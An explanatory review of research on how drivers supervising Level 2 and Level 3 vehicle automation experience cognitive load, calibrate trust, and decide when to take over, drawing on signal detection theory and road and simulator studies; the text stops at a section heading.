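# Cognitive load, trust calibration and unnecessary driver intervention in automated driving

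## What does a driver supervising automation do, and what do load, trust and reliance mean?

Many new cars can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves on some roads, but the driver must keep watching and step in when something goes wrong. Researchers study how much mental capacity this supervision takes, how much drivers trust the car, and when and why they take back control. In a July 2026 survey funded by the Italian brake maker Brembo, 30% of more than 1,000 transport specialists named the misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading source of safety problems (Reuters, *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds*, 2026).

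### The supervising task

Suppose a driver is using such a system on a motorway at 110 km/h. It keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the traffic ahead. In 300 metres, cones close off one lane, temporary yellow lines run across the old white ones, and a lorry is moving slowly through the gap. The car covers about 30 metres a second, so she has roughly ten seconds, and the car has not started to slow. The system may brake later than she would and still leave room to spare, but it may also follow the wrong set of lines. She has to watch the road, predict what the car will do and decide whether to brake. The longer she waits to see what it does, the less room she has left if she needs to brake.

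Braking at once is cautious, but then she never finds out what the car would have done. Lee and See point out in *Trust in automation* that people can observe automation that carries out actions only while they rely on it. Their 2004 review supplied the field's most widely used definition of trust. A driver who always steps in early gets little evidence that could change her mind.

Engineers call this kind of system Level 2, on a scale from 0 to 5 that the engineering society SAE maintains. The automation steers, accelerates and brakes, and the driver must watch the road throughout. In SAE's chart (2022), the person in the driver's seat is driving whenever the system is on, even with her feet off the pedals. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, describes the driver's role in *Levels of Automation* as "you drive, you monitor." UNECE, the United Nations commission that sets vehicle standards,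 also leaves responsibility with the driver in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), its international rules for approving these systems. It warns there that a system may fail to recognise some conditions on the road.

The driver's duty to supervise a Level 2 system stays the same however capable the system becomes. *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, by the motoring journalist DeMattia, describes a system that can take a car through a city from starting point to destination. Mercedes classes it as Level 2, so the driver still has to pay attention and take over when necessary. In January 2026 UN delegates endorsed new rules that let Level 2 cars overtake without the driver's confirmation and, on motorways, let drivers take their hands off the wheel. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objected in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving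 rules* (2026) that a driver can look straight ahead while thinking about something else. UNECE had already conceded in 2024 that cameras and sensors can check hands and eyes but cannot directly detect a wandering mind.

At Level 3, a driver approaching the same roadworks may have stopped watching the road altogether, and the car has to signal when it is reaching the limit of what it can handle. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) gives a work zone as one example of such a limit. After the signal, the driver has to look up, work out what is going on and resume control within a reasonable time. UN News (2026) reported in June that the first global rules for cars that handle the whole driving task require such cars to drive at least as well as a competent human.

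Findings about Level 2 drivers don't automatically apply to Level 3 drivers, or vice versa. A Level 2 driver has to watch for the whole trip and notice problems herself. A Level 3 driver gets a signal to take over, and much of her load at that moment comes from what she was doing beforehand.

### Cognitive load and stress

Cognitive load is the share of a driver's limited mental capacity that her current tasks take up. Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019), in *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*, follow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's capacity model of 1973 and treat it as a ratio:

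cognitive load = task demands ÷ available resources

The ratio can rise because demands increase, as they do at roadworks, or because resources shrink, as they do after a bad night's sleep. The demands also depend on the standard that a driver sets herself. Someone who wants to check every move the car makes has a harder job than someone who glances up for brake lights, in the same car on the same road. A driver can also raise her resources somewhat for a while by making an extra effort. She notices that effort, which is partly why researchers can ask her to rate her load as well as test it by timing her responses to a simple signal.

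Experienced drivers keep their lane and following distance with hardly any cognitive load because these tasks have become automatic through practice. A Level 2 system takes over these same tasks, so on one theory that Stapel and colleagues discuss, it should reduce an experienced driver's load little or not at all compared with manual driving. Monitoring the system, however, is a new task for the driver.

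Christopher Wickens proposed in 1981 that people have separate pools of mental resources for seeing, hearing and touch, for spatial and verbal thinking, and for responding with hands, feet or voice. He added a general cognitive resource that all tasks share. In this model, a spoken direction interferes very little with watching the cones, but the same direction on the centre screen interferes a lot. A difficult phone call on a headset leaves the eyes and hands free, but it uses the general resource that the driver needs to judge whether the car will brake for the lorry.

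Very low demand causes trouble as well. Dick de Waard described the relation between demand and load in 1996 as a U, which Stapel and colleagues divide into three regions:

- **Underload:** demand is so low or monotonous that attention drifts.
- **Optimal load:** performance is good, and moderate changes in demand make little difference to it.
- **Overload:** demands exceed the driver's resources, and her performance falls despite the extra effort.

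Load is the ratio of demand to resources, yet it rises again when demand is very low, because a driver who notices herself getting drowsy has to work at staying alert. That work can be counted as an additional task, or the drowsiness as a loss of resources, and the ratio rises either way. Taking tasks away from a driver who already has too little to do therefore does not help. A driver who meets roadworks after an hour of empty motorway could go from one end of the curve to the other within seconds.

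Stress differs from load. It is the strained state that arises when a driver judges that the demands exceed her ability to cope. An experienced driver steering through the cones may be near the limit of her capacity and still be calm, while a first-time user on an empty road may have almost nothing to do but be tense because she doubts that she could react in time. Load and stress probably go together near overload. Even so, slower responses to a signal in an experiment show only that load was higher, and separate evidence is needed to show that the driver was under stress.

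### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as the driver's attitude that the car will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving control to the car. They connect the two using a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. At the roadworks, the driver might believe that the car has slowed for every queue so far. Trust is the attitude that grows out of this belief. She then intends to let the car carry on, and relies on it by keeping her foot off the brake.

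A driver can trust the system without relying on it. She may trust it completely but have switched it off a minute ago to let someone merge, and the cones are now too close for her to switch it on again. Or she may be leaving at the next exit and not bother to switch it on. A driver can also rely on the system without trusting it much. She may doubt that the car will follow the yellow lines but have even less faith in her own steering between concrete barriers, or she may be hunting for an exit while a child screams in the back. The research that Lee and See review fits these cases. People with little confidence in their own ability were more inclined to use automatic control, and having several other tasks to do seemed to increase reliance. Walker and colleagues also name workload and time pressure among the conditions that determine whether trust leads to reliance.

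Load can change reliance without changing trust, which makes its effects hard to study. If a busy driver leaves the car in control, a researcher who infers trust from behaviour will conclude that load increased the driver's trust. A questionnaire might show that the driver's trust stayed the same or fell.

Trust calibration is the fit between a driver's trust and what the automation can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. The same degree of confidence may be about right on an open motorway and far too high among cones and conflicting lines, so Lee and See also ask how specific trust is, meaning how closely it follows the car's ability from one function or moment to the next. Trust takes some time to adjust fully. In work by Lee and Neville Moray with an automated pump, a fault affected trust most straight away, and the remaining effect faded exponentially.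 Their equation accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in how operators relied on the automation. If drivers are similar, our driver's trust on reaching the roadworks still reflects the previous hour of smooth motorway.

More driving does not necessarily correct this. Walker and colleagues argue that experience depends more on the range of situations a driver has met than on the kilometres driven. They describe a study by Matthias Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 people drove a fixed route ten times over two months with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. The participants had read about the system in the owner's manual. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth, but they tended to forget limitations that they never met on the road. Their trust had become stable but not necessarily well calibrated. A driver in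 that position could be quite wrong about how the system would handle the first roadworks she meets.

Trust calibration is also hard to measure, because a trust score of five out of seven has no natural counterpart in failures per thousand kilometres. Walker and colleagues observe that researchers more often assess calibration by judgement than quantify it. A study that reports higher trust cannot show that calibration improved unless it also establishes what the car could do. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust."

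### The account under test

A common account of needless driver intervention combines these ideas into four links:

1. Supervising an automated car raises the driver's cognitive load.
2. High load, partly by way of stress, makes her decisions worse.
3. High load also upsets her trust, so that it no longer fits the car's ability.
4. As a result she brakes, steers or takes over where the automation would have coped safely.

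The proposed cure is a better interface, with intuitive feedback about what the car is doing and simpler displays.

This account is plausible, but it differs from what experts have assumed. The introduction to UNECE's rules states that Level 2 systems reduce the driver's workload, which contradicts the first link. The third link doesn't specify whether trust rises or falls. Only distrust gives a driver a reason to brake unnecessarily, whereas overtrust leads her not to brake when she should. UNECE worries about overtrust because it expects drivers to trust better systems more and supervise them less. Lee and See report a similar pattern from research on aviation-type monitoring tasks, where people with reliable automation and several other jobs to do missed failures that they almost always caught when monitoring was their only job. For the account to hold, load must reduce trust enough to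 outweigh busy people's tendency to leave the automation running.

Low trust may also cause high load, rather than the other way round. Lee and See cite a 1999 driving study in which low trust in automated hazard signs, combined with low self-confidence, increased drivers' workload. Similarly, our driver at the roadworks could doubt the car and so watch it harder, which would raise her load. She would then show high load, low trust and an early foot on the brake, as the four links predict, although the load did not cause the distrust. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to change load or trust deliberately and measure the effect on the other.

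Informing the driver can conflict with keeping her load low. She needs information to judge what the car can do, and UNECE requires manufacturers to provide enough of it for her to supervise. But reading a display takes capacity, mostly the visual capacity she needs for watching the road. A simpler display might lower her load but leave out the indication that the car has detected a lorry.

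## When is a driver's intervention unnecessary, and what does it cost?

Suppose the driver at the roadworks brakes, and the car would have slowed for the lorry by itself a second later. Her intervention is unnecessary in the sense used in the fourth link of the account, because the automation would have coped safely. But she cannot know that, because she has only the cones, two sets of lines and a car that has not yet slowed to go on. Given that evidence and what is at stake, she is right to brake. An intervention is unreasonable only if the driver should have left the car alone on the evidence she had.

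The two standards can lead to different judgements of the same takeover. In October 2018 a test car belonging to Waymo, which develops driverless taxis, was driving itself at about 34 km/h through Mountain View, California. A car on its left began to pull into its lane to get round a lorry. The test driver took control, moved into the lane on the right and hit a motorcyclist who was passing. In its collision report, Waymo (2018) wrote that he had taken over "out of an abundance of caution". Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a simulation in which the car, left to itself, slowed, shifted slightly within its lane and avoided the collision. If the simulation is right (and Waymo had an interest in that result), the takeover was unnecessary by outcome. It was probably still reasonable, because the other car was moving into his lane. Whether he carried it out well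 is a separate question, since he swerved into a lane where he had not seen the motorcyclist.

*Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes optional takeovers, which the driver makes because she prefers to, from mandatory ones, which she makes because she judges that the automation cannot drive. A mandatory takeover may still be unnecessary, because her judgment may be wrong. Optional takeovers can also be harmful. Lu and colleagues give the example of a driver who takes control in a fast, tightly spaced platoon, where the automation is better at keeping the gap than she is.

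### A threshold for acting

Signal detection theory can describe these decisions. The driver steps in when the evidence that the car is about to fail passes some threshold. This evidence is usually stronger before a failure than in a safe situation, but some safe situations look more dangerous than some real failures. If the car is about to fail, stepping in is a hit and not stepping in is a miss. If the car would have handled the situation, stepping in is a false alarm and not stepping in is a correct rejection. False alarms are the interventions that are unnecessary by outcome.

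The driver's sensitivity and threshold determine how often each of these happens. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well she can tell safe situations from failures. It is the distance between the average evidence in each, in standard deviations. The threshold is how much evidence she requires before acting. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) explains that a person with a given sensitivity can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms.

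In an invented example, a driver faces 1,000 situations, of which 10 are failures that need intervention. She has a d′ of 2.5 and a threshold 1.5 standard deviations above the safe average, so she catches about 84% of the failures and makes about 66 needless interventions. If cognitive load reduces her d′ to 1.5 and her threshold stays the same, she still makes about 66 needless interventions but catches only half of the failures. To catch 84% again, she has to lower her threshold to 0.5, which raises her needless interventions to about 305.

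So lower sensitivity does not by itself produce needless interventions. It produces misses, unless the driver compensates by acting on weaker evidence. Whether she should do that depends on how common failures are and how bad each mistake is. Lynn and colleagues give a formula for the expected value of any threshold, which weights the payoff of each of the four outcomes by its probability. The best threshold follows from it. Lowering the threshold a little adds some hits and some false alarms, and it is worth doing until the extra false alarms cost as much as the extra hits save. At that point:

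L = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

Here p is the share of situations in which the car fails, and L is the likelihood of the evidence at the threshold in a failure divided by its likelihood in a safe situation. Each cost is relative to the correct choice in the same situation. If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width in failures and in safe situations, the best threshold is d′/2 + ln(L)/d′.

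The best threshold is higher when failures are rare. With 10 failures in 1,000, and misses and false alarms equally bad, L is 99 and the best threshold for the unloaded driver is about 3.1. She would then make roughly one unnecessary intervention and miss seven of the ten failures. But a crash is far worse than a touch of the brakes, which lowers the best threshold. Her actual threshold of 1.5 is the best one if a miss is about 53 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio she should intervene whenever the chance of failure is above 1 in 54. About 89% of her interventions then turn out to be unnecessary, although all of them are reasonable.

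By the same calculation, if this driver lowered her threshold to 0.5 and her sensitivity stayed the same, she would make 239 more unnecessary interventions and catch between one and two more failures. Because a missed failure counts as 53 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention, those 239 interventions would be unreasonable as well as unnecessary.

For the loaded driver, the best response to a d′ of 1.5 lies between standing still and catching as many failures as before:

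| Driver | d′ | Threshold | Failures caught, of 10 | Needless interventions, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unloaded | 2.5 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 66 |
| Loaded, same threshold | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 66 |
| Loaded, best threshold at 53 to 1 | 1.5 | 1.17 | 6.3 | 120 |
| Loaded, catching as many as before | 1.5 | 0.5 | 8.4 | 305 |

In the third row, needless interventions nearly double even though the driver makes the best decision available to her and her opinion of the car has not changed. Load could therefore cause needless interventions by making the driver see less clearly, without the poor decisions or disrupted trust that the account under test uses to explain them.

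Better automation also raises the best threshold for intervening. If only 1 situation in 1,000 needed intervention, the unloaded driver's best threshold would rise to about 2.4. She would make about 8 needless interventions per 1,000 situations and miss nearly half of the remaining failures.

It isn't clear how close real drivers come to the best threshold. In laboratory tasks, according to Lynn and colleagues, people do not easily adjust their thresholds when experimenters change the payoffs. Drivers may do better when they have time to think. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked 315 people in China to rate what they would gain or lose by decisions such as avoiding a collision when the car suggested it. They then put 54 people in a simulator where the car gave suggestions of varying accuracy. With more than 3.5 seconds to decide, people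 came close to the choices that were best by these ratings. In a further experiment with less time, they tended to avoid the collision whatever the car suggested, as if their threshold had dropped. However, time pressure is different from cognitive load, and the study judged choices by people's own ratings rather than by crashes avoided.

The model also simplifies the driver's task to one look and one decision, whereas a real driver can rest her foot on the brake and wait half a second for better evidence. It counts every hit as a success, although some drivers who intervene for good reason will still crash.

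### Why drivers switch the automation off

Most takeovers on real roads probably have little to do with doubts about the car. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers of Level 2 systems by 364 drivers, mostly in North America. The recordings came from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that either drove the car or logged what the factory system did. Turns accounted for 25% of the takeovers, stops at lights and signs for 19%, and lane changes for 16%. Only 38% happened while the car was keeping its lane or following traffic. These labels are somewhat rough, since only 79% matched when the team relabelled 325 clips blind.

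Some of these planned takeovers were necessary, since a system that cannot handle a red light needs a driver to stop for it. Others happened only because the driver wanted to go somewhere else. Neither kind is the anxious intervention that the account describes, and a study that counts all takeovers together will mostly count turns and traffic lights.

Even takeovers on the open highway are often planned. Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023), in *Takeover Context Matters*, used data from a long-running Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project that records people's everyday driving. They grouped 214 takeovers from Cadillac's Super Cruise and 525 from Tesla's Autopilot by how the car moved in the next ten seconds. In roughly two thirds, the driver carried on at about 100 km/h with little braking or steering. About 40% of these calm takeovers came within a minute of an exit. Drivers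 braked much harder in another group, but 42% of those takeovers with Super Cruise and 50% with Autopilot also came shortly before an exit. Hard braking therefore doesn't reliably show that something had gone wrong. The sample was only 16 drivers, all men.

Some of the other interventions come from discomfort or preference. In *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, a survey of people who use these systems, 76% reported switching the automation off when they did not trust it, and 68% when driving was fun. The 103 Tesla users interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) also mentioned uneasy passengers, unnatural driving and embarrassment in front of other road users. They mentioned stress too, but as a reaction to what the car did, whereas in the account it comes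 from high load.

Precaution was one of the most common reasons for taking over in these interviews. Nordhoff counted 138 mentions of anticipated failure, where drivers took over before the car could finish a manoeuvre because they had more confidence in their own skill. Heavy or complex traffic had 80 mentions, bad weather 75, and enjoyment of manual driving 17. A program produced these counts by searching for pairs of key terms within ten words of each other, so they measure how often a topic came up, not how often drivers took over. Nordhoff's definition of anticipated failure also includes discomfort and lack of trust, so the count doesn't distinguish sound precautions from nervous ones. The interviewees were also not typical drivers, since they were mostly men recruited from Tesla forums and other online communities.

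Wang and Zhou looked for signs of precautionary takeovers in how the car moved. They fitted a model of human braking to drivers' behavior after takeovers, then used it to predict the looming a human driver would have produced in the second before. Looming is the speed at which the car is closing on the vehicle ahead, divided by the gap. The odds of a takeover in the next quarter-second were about 20% higher for each 0.01 per second by which actual looming exceeded the prediction. Drivers seem to step in when the car lets a gap close faster than a person would. This is a reasonable sign of trouble, but it would also lead drivers to take over unnecessarily from a car that brakes later than people do and still stops in time. Comparing actual with predicted looming improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly over simpler measures such as closing speed.

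Real failures do happen. Nordhoff's interviewees described cars that steered into adjacent traffic, ran red lights and braked hard for no reason. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found that the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead in 323 of them. In 97 of those, a vehicle clearly visible on video was missing from the car's recorded data, or appeared there late or inconsistently. The fault could be in the automation or only in the recording. Wang and Zhou also selected safety-critical cases largely by what happened after the takeover, such as hard braking or rapid steering, so the driver's reaction may have created the danger in some of them.

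None of these field studies can show whether a takeover was needed, because the takeover prevents researchers from seeing what the car would have done next. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that their data do not establish how a conflict would have developed with the automation still on. Researchers therefore cannot calculate d′ for drivers on the road, because that requires separate counts of hits and false alarms.

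Experimenters can get round this by arranging for the car to succeed. Researchers at VTTI, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, put 36 people in a test-track car that braked or steered to avoid a box in its lane. Most left it alone, and those who did intervene did so safely. (Simulator studies can do the same with automation that never fails.)

The best evidence from public roads comes from simulating what the car would have done if the driver hadn't taken over. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) analysed 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. For each takeover, they fed the car's sensor recordings into the software version it had been running and let the software drive on. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user's recorded path, they replaced that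 path with a model of how a person would react to avoid a collision. More than 99.9% of the simulated takeovers ended without contact. There were 29 simulated contacts, so if the percentage covers the same miles, the operators took over at least 29,000 times.

Schwall and colleagues note that only a tiny fraction of takeovers were related to safety, so the 99.9% figure includes a great many routine ones and doesn't show that 99.9% of precautionary takeovers were needless. A simulated run without contact could also include a near miss, which few people would count as the system coping safely. The drivers were trained operators supervising a system built to drive without anyone at the wheel, on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph. An ordinary driver with a Level 2 car might well have more failures to catch and be worse at spotting them.

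### Costs and benefits of precaution

Those 29 contacts support a low threshold for intervention. Five would have been serious enough to set off an airbag. Schwall and colleagues conclude that cautious takeovers made testing safer, even though almost none were needed to avoid contact.

An intervention can also create a danger of its own, as it did for the motorcyclist in Mountain View. Abrupt braking gives the driver behind less time to react, and rear-end collisions are common enough for this to matter. In the Phoenix data, 14 of the 18 contacts that actually occurred were other vehicles running into the back of a Waymo car. But the Waymo car was slowing down in only two of those 14, so these collisions are little help in estimating how much risk sudden braking adds.

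Manual control can also be unsteady just after a takeover, and danger does not end when the driver steps in. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time left before a collision, at current speeds, was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, it reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. Taking over did not necessarily make things worse, since drivers step in when a situation is deteriorating and brakes take time to work. But the results do mean that a driver who waits until she is certain may take over too late.

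A driver who switches the system off also loses its benefits. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) point out in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* that automation cannot deliver its safety benefits while it is off. It is hard to say how much she loses, since Nordhoff's later paper describes the safety benefits of partial automation beyond crash avoidance as unclear. If she briefly touches the brakes on an open road, she may only lose some comfort and have to switch the system back on. If she steps in early every time, she also never finds out what the car can do, as Lee and See pointed out.

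How much harm a needless intervention does depends heavily on how the driver intervenes. Easing off early does much less harm than swerving late, and a sensible driver should accept more false alarms when each does less harm. If the unloaded driver in the example halved the harm of each needless intervention by acting more gently, her best threshold would fall from 1.5 to about 1.2. She would then drive more safely, catching nine of the ten failures, although she would make about 110 needless interventions instead of 66.

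## Does supervising an automated car raise or lower cognitive load?

People who are used to Level 2 automation often say it makes driving easier. But when researchers test these drivers' spare mental capacity, they tend to find no more than in manual driving, and sometimes less. So whether supervising an automated car raises cognitive load, which is the first link of the account, depends partly on how a study measures load.

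### How researchers measure load

The simplest way to measure cognitive load is to ask drivers about it. In the NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), drivers rate a drive they have just finished on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they did. Most studies average the six ratings, and many convert the result to a scale from 0 to 100%. The ratings reflect conscious effort but miss any mental capacity that drivers use without noticing. The average can also fall just because drivers' arms and feet have less to do.

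An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. In *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation*, De Winter, Stanton and colleagues (2016) reported two simulator experiments with 24 and 27 people. They found that imperfect automation reduced the mental and physical demands of driving but could also be frustrating.

The detection-response task tests spare capacity instead. Every three to five seconds the driver hears a tone or feels a buzz and presses a button strapped to her finger. The more of her capacity driving takes up, the later she presses, and sometimes she misses the signal. Because a tone or buzz leaves her eyes free, the test mostly measures the general resource in Wickens's model. It is a poor measure of purely visual load, and it adds a small load of its own.

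Slow responses are also ambiguous, because they can come from drowsiness as well as high cognitive load. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, warn that researchers should not interpret them without a second measure. They review an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (not the Zhang and colleagues cited in the previous section) in which 48 people spent an hour in a simulator, some driving manually and some at Level 2. The Level 2 drivers became slower than the manual drivers only after 40 minutes. By then their brain activity showed more of the alpha waves associated with fatigue, so they were probably slower because they were getting tired rather than because their cognitive load had risen.

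Researchers can record signals from the body continuously without giving the driver anything extra to do. Pupils widen under load, especially heavy load, but they also react to light, so driving in and out of shade can mask the effect. Mental effort tends to raise heart rate and make the intervals between beats more even. Movement, talking and changes in breathing also affect the heart, and all three are common in real driving.

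Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers usually take stronger theta waves (4 to 8 cycles a second) at the front of the head as a sign of load and stronger alpha waves (8 to 12 cycles a second) as a sign of fatigue, although some treat stronger alpha waves as a sign of load too. Researchers can also play unexpected sounds and measure a brain response called the P3a, which peaks about a third of a second after each sound. A weaker P3a may mean that the driver has little capacity to spare, or that she has decided the sounds don't matter.

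Eye trackers show where a driver is looking, which is better evidence of whether she is supervising the car than of how hard she finds the task. A driver who keeps glancing at the centre screen may have spare mental capacity, or she may be struggling to work out what the car is doing.

### Felt and measured load in a Tesla

Ratings and tests disagreed most clearly in a study from the Netherlands. In March 2017, Stapel and colleagues had 16 people drive a Tesla Model S 75D, with an early version of Autopilot, over about 150 km of motorway. Eight were Tesla owners from an online forum, nearly all of whom used Autopilot every day. The other eight had never used driving automation. Fifteen of the 16 were men.

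Each person drove on two roads, once manually and once with Autopilot on each. The busy road was the eastern side of Amsterdam's ring road, with 10 to 13 entries and exits. The monotonous road was a straight motorway between Almere and Lelystad, where drivers usually followed a lorry at about 85 km/h. Each of the four drives included five minutes with the detection-response task and five without. An instructor sat in the passenger seat, and the team repeatedly told drivers to stay attentive.

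| Drivers and road | Response time, manual | Response time, Autopilot | Rated load, manual | Rated load, Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, busy | 491 ms | 548 ms | 48% | 24% |
| New, busy | 460 ms | 532 ms | 43% | 43% |
| Experienced, monotonous | 386 ms | 379 ms | 32% | 10% |
| New, monotonous | 420 ms | 451 ms | 30% | 25% |

Experienced users rated their load about 23 points lower with Autopilot than without it, while new users noticed no clear difference. But across both groups, drivers responded to signals 38 ms more slowly with Autopilot on. They did not miss significantly more signals, but with only 72 signals per drive, the test could hardly have detected a small increase.

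Supervising Autopilot slowed responses by 38 ms compared with driving manually. That is a noticeable increase in load relative to the effect of driving itself, which slows responses by about 52 ms compared with not driving, according to the international standard for the test. Road type and talking had much larger effects. Responses were 99 ms slower on the busy road than on the monotonous one, and 240 ms slower when drivers were talking than when they were silent.

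With Autopilot, responses slowed by 64 ms on the ring road, where traffic was dense, but by only 13 ms on the monotonous road. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.065), so the experiment suggests but does not establish that automation adds more load in busy traffic.

Drowsiness probably doesn't explain the slower responses. Drivers did not rate themselves as sleepier with Autopilot, and their responses did not slow over time. Boredom should have slowed them most behind the lorry, where Autopilot made almost no difference. The heart measurements were inconclusive. Stapel and colleagues found no effect of automation or even of traffic on them, and suspect that talking, grip on the wheel and the general variability of road driving masked any effect.

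Stapel and colleagues think experienced users felt less loaded because drivers underestimate how much capacity attentive monitoring takes. Relief from steering cannot be the whole explanation, because experienced users also rated the mental demand lower. But people who join a Tesla forum may like their cars and rate them well on everything. The experiment can't rule this out, since it tested no experienced users of another make. The samples are also very small. Only six of the eight experienced users recruited supplied usable response times, and one of the eight was the safety instructor, who had already watched eight other people do the experiment.

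If drivers do underestimate the load, they may take on other tasks that they don't have the capacity for. A 2018 experiment by Solís-Marcos and colleagues, which Stapel and colleagues describe, is consistent with this. In it, 23 drivers of a Volvo S90 did a visual task at the wheel. With the car's Level 2 system on, they rated their mental effort lower than in manual driving (67% against 79%) and looked at the task for longer at a time, but they made more errors on it.

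### Ratings on other roads and in other cars

Stapel and colleagues had expected automation to reduce load on both measures, because most earlier research suggested it would. They cite a 2014 review by Joost de Winter and colleagues of 32 studies, mostly in simulators. On average, people rated their load 21 points lower in automated driving than in manual driving, but only 13.5 points lower in the few conditions that would count as Level 2. Much of the 21-point reduction therefore seems to come from cars that needed less supervision.

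Experience doesn't fully explain these ratings. On the Dutch motorways, only experienced users reported a reduction in load, but new users in simulators reported one about as large. Stapel and colleagues suspect this is because nobody can get hurt in a simulator. A new user who isn't sure what the car will do has more reason to watch it closely at 100 km/h on a real road.

Some road studies have found higher load ratings with automation. In a 2016 experiment by Banks and Stanton, 32 people rated their load at 42% with a prototype Level 2 system and 27% without it. But they used the automation for only nine minutes, while also dealing with a head-up display, suggestions to overtake and an interviewer's questions. They also reported problems with how the system behaved. The higher ratings probably reflect the demands of learning an awkward new system, and may be a poor guide to the load of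 supervising a familiar one.

Kim, Revell and colleagues (2023), in *Partially automated driving has higher workload than manual driving*, also found higher workload ratings with automation, in three contemporary cars with Level 2 features driven on motorways and in towns. Ratings were higher in towns than on motorways and among less experienced drivers. The study had only eight participants, and Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *From Driver to Supervisor*, point out that all of them belonged to the project team.

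At the other extreme, Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues recorded an average rating of only 19% in *Acclimatizing to automation*. In March 2016, nine employees of a large car company supervised a Tesla Model S 90D as it followed another car on British motorways, in two drives of about half an hour each. The ratings fell from the first drive to the second. None of the nine had used Autopilot before, but all had advanced driver training and were used to simpler assistance systems, which may be why they found it easy so quickly. The study had no manual drive for comparison, so it shows that supervising can feel undemanding, but not that it feels easier than driving.

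The kind of traffic probably matters as well. In 2016 Naujoks and colleagues tested 32 people in a Mercedes E-Class in congestion, and the drivers reported less mental effort with the automation on. Those already familiar with adaptive cruise control also did more side tasks when the automation was on, particularly at lower speeds. In a slow queue, the car takes over the tedious stopping and starting, and the driver has few surprises to watch for. The Amsterdam ring road was also busy, but supervising took much more work there because the driver had to keep checking how the car would deal with vehicles joining and leaving at motorway speed.

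### What the combined studies show

Vasta and Biondi conclude that manual driving and Level 2 impose similar levels of cognitive load. They combined 41 studies, published between 2010 and May 2024, that compared the two modes. The studies had 1,482 participants in total, and 19 took place on the road and 22 in simulators. Because the studies measured load differently, Vasta and Biondi expressed each difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. Overall, load was 0.04 standard deviations higher in manual driving (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.15).

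The average conceals a disagreement between measures, however:

| Measure | Mode with higher load | Size of difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Manual | 0.23 | No |
| Behavioural tests, mostly detection-response | Level 2 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Physiological signals | Level 2 | 0.03 | No |

The pattern is the same as in the Dutch Tesla study, though much weaker. The overall figure is close to zero partly because it averages ratings and tests that lean in opposite directions. It is good evidence against a large effect either way, but much weaker evidence that automation makes no difference to a given driver on a given road.

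Even the evidence for a difference on behavioural tests is weak. Only two of the eight studies behind it found a significant effect on their own, and one of those was Stapel and colleagues' experiment. The load results also showed signs of publication bias, so studies that found no significant difference may have gone unpublished. A larger study by Lohani and colleagues (2021), with 71 drivers on real roads, found no difference between the modes in response times, heart rate or heart rate variability.

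The ratings varied more between studies than chance would explain, and whether drivers had a second task accounted for some of this variation. Drivers who had one in both modes rated manual driving as clearly more demanding, by 0.58, while the difference was only 0.06 for drivers without one. Perhaps automation frees some capacity that drivers notice only when they have another use for it. But drivers with a second task may also have watched the road less carefully during automated driving, which would make it feel easier too.

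The eye-tracking results support this second possibility. When the automation was on, drivers looked less at the road and mirrors and more elsewhere. The difference was 0.51, much larger than any of the overall differences in load, and it showed no sign of publication bias. Some of the extra glances went to the instrument panel, which a supervisor has good reason to check, but drivers also looked more at other things away from the road. They also did somewhat more non-driving tasks, but this result came mainly from three simulator samples, and the road studies showed no reliable difference.

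Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers regulate their own load by looking for something else to do when the car takes over the steering and driving becomes dull. If so, load may be similar in manual and automated driving because drivers supervise less and do other things instead, so the similarity doesn't mean that supervising properly takes as much capacity as driving.

### Automation without the duty to watch

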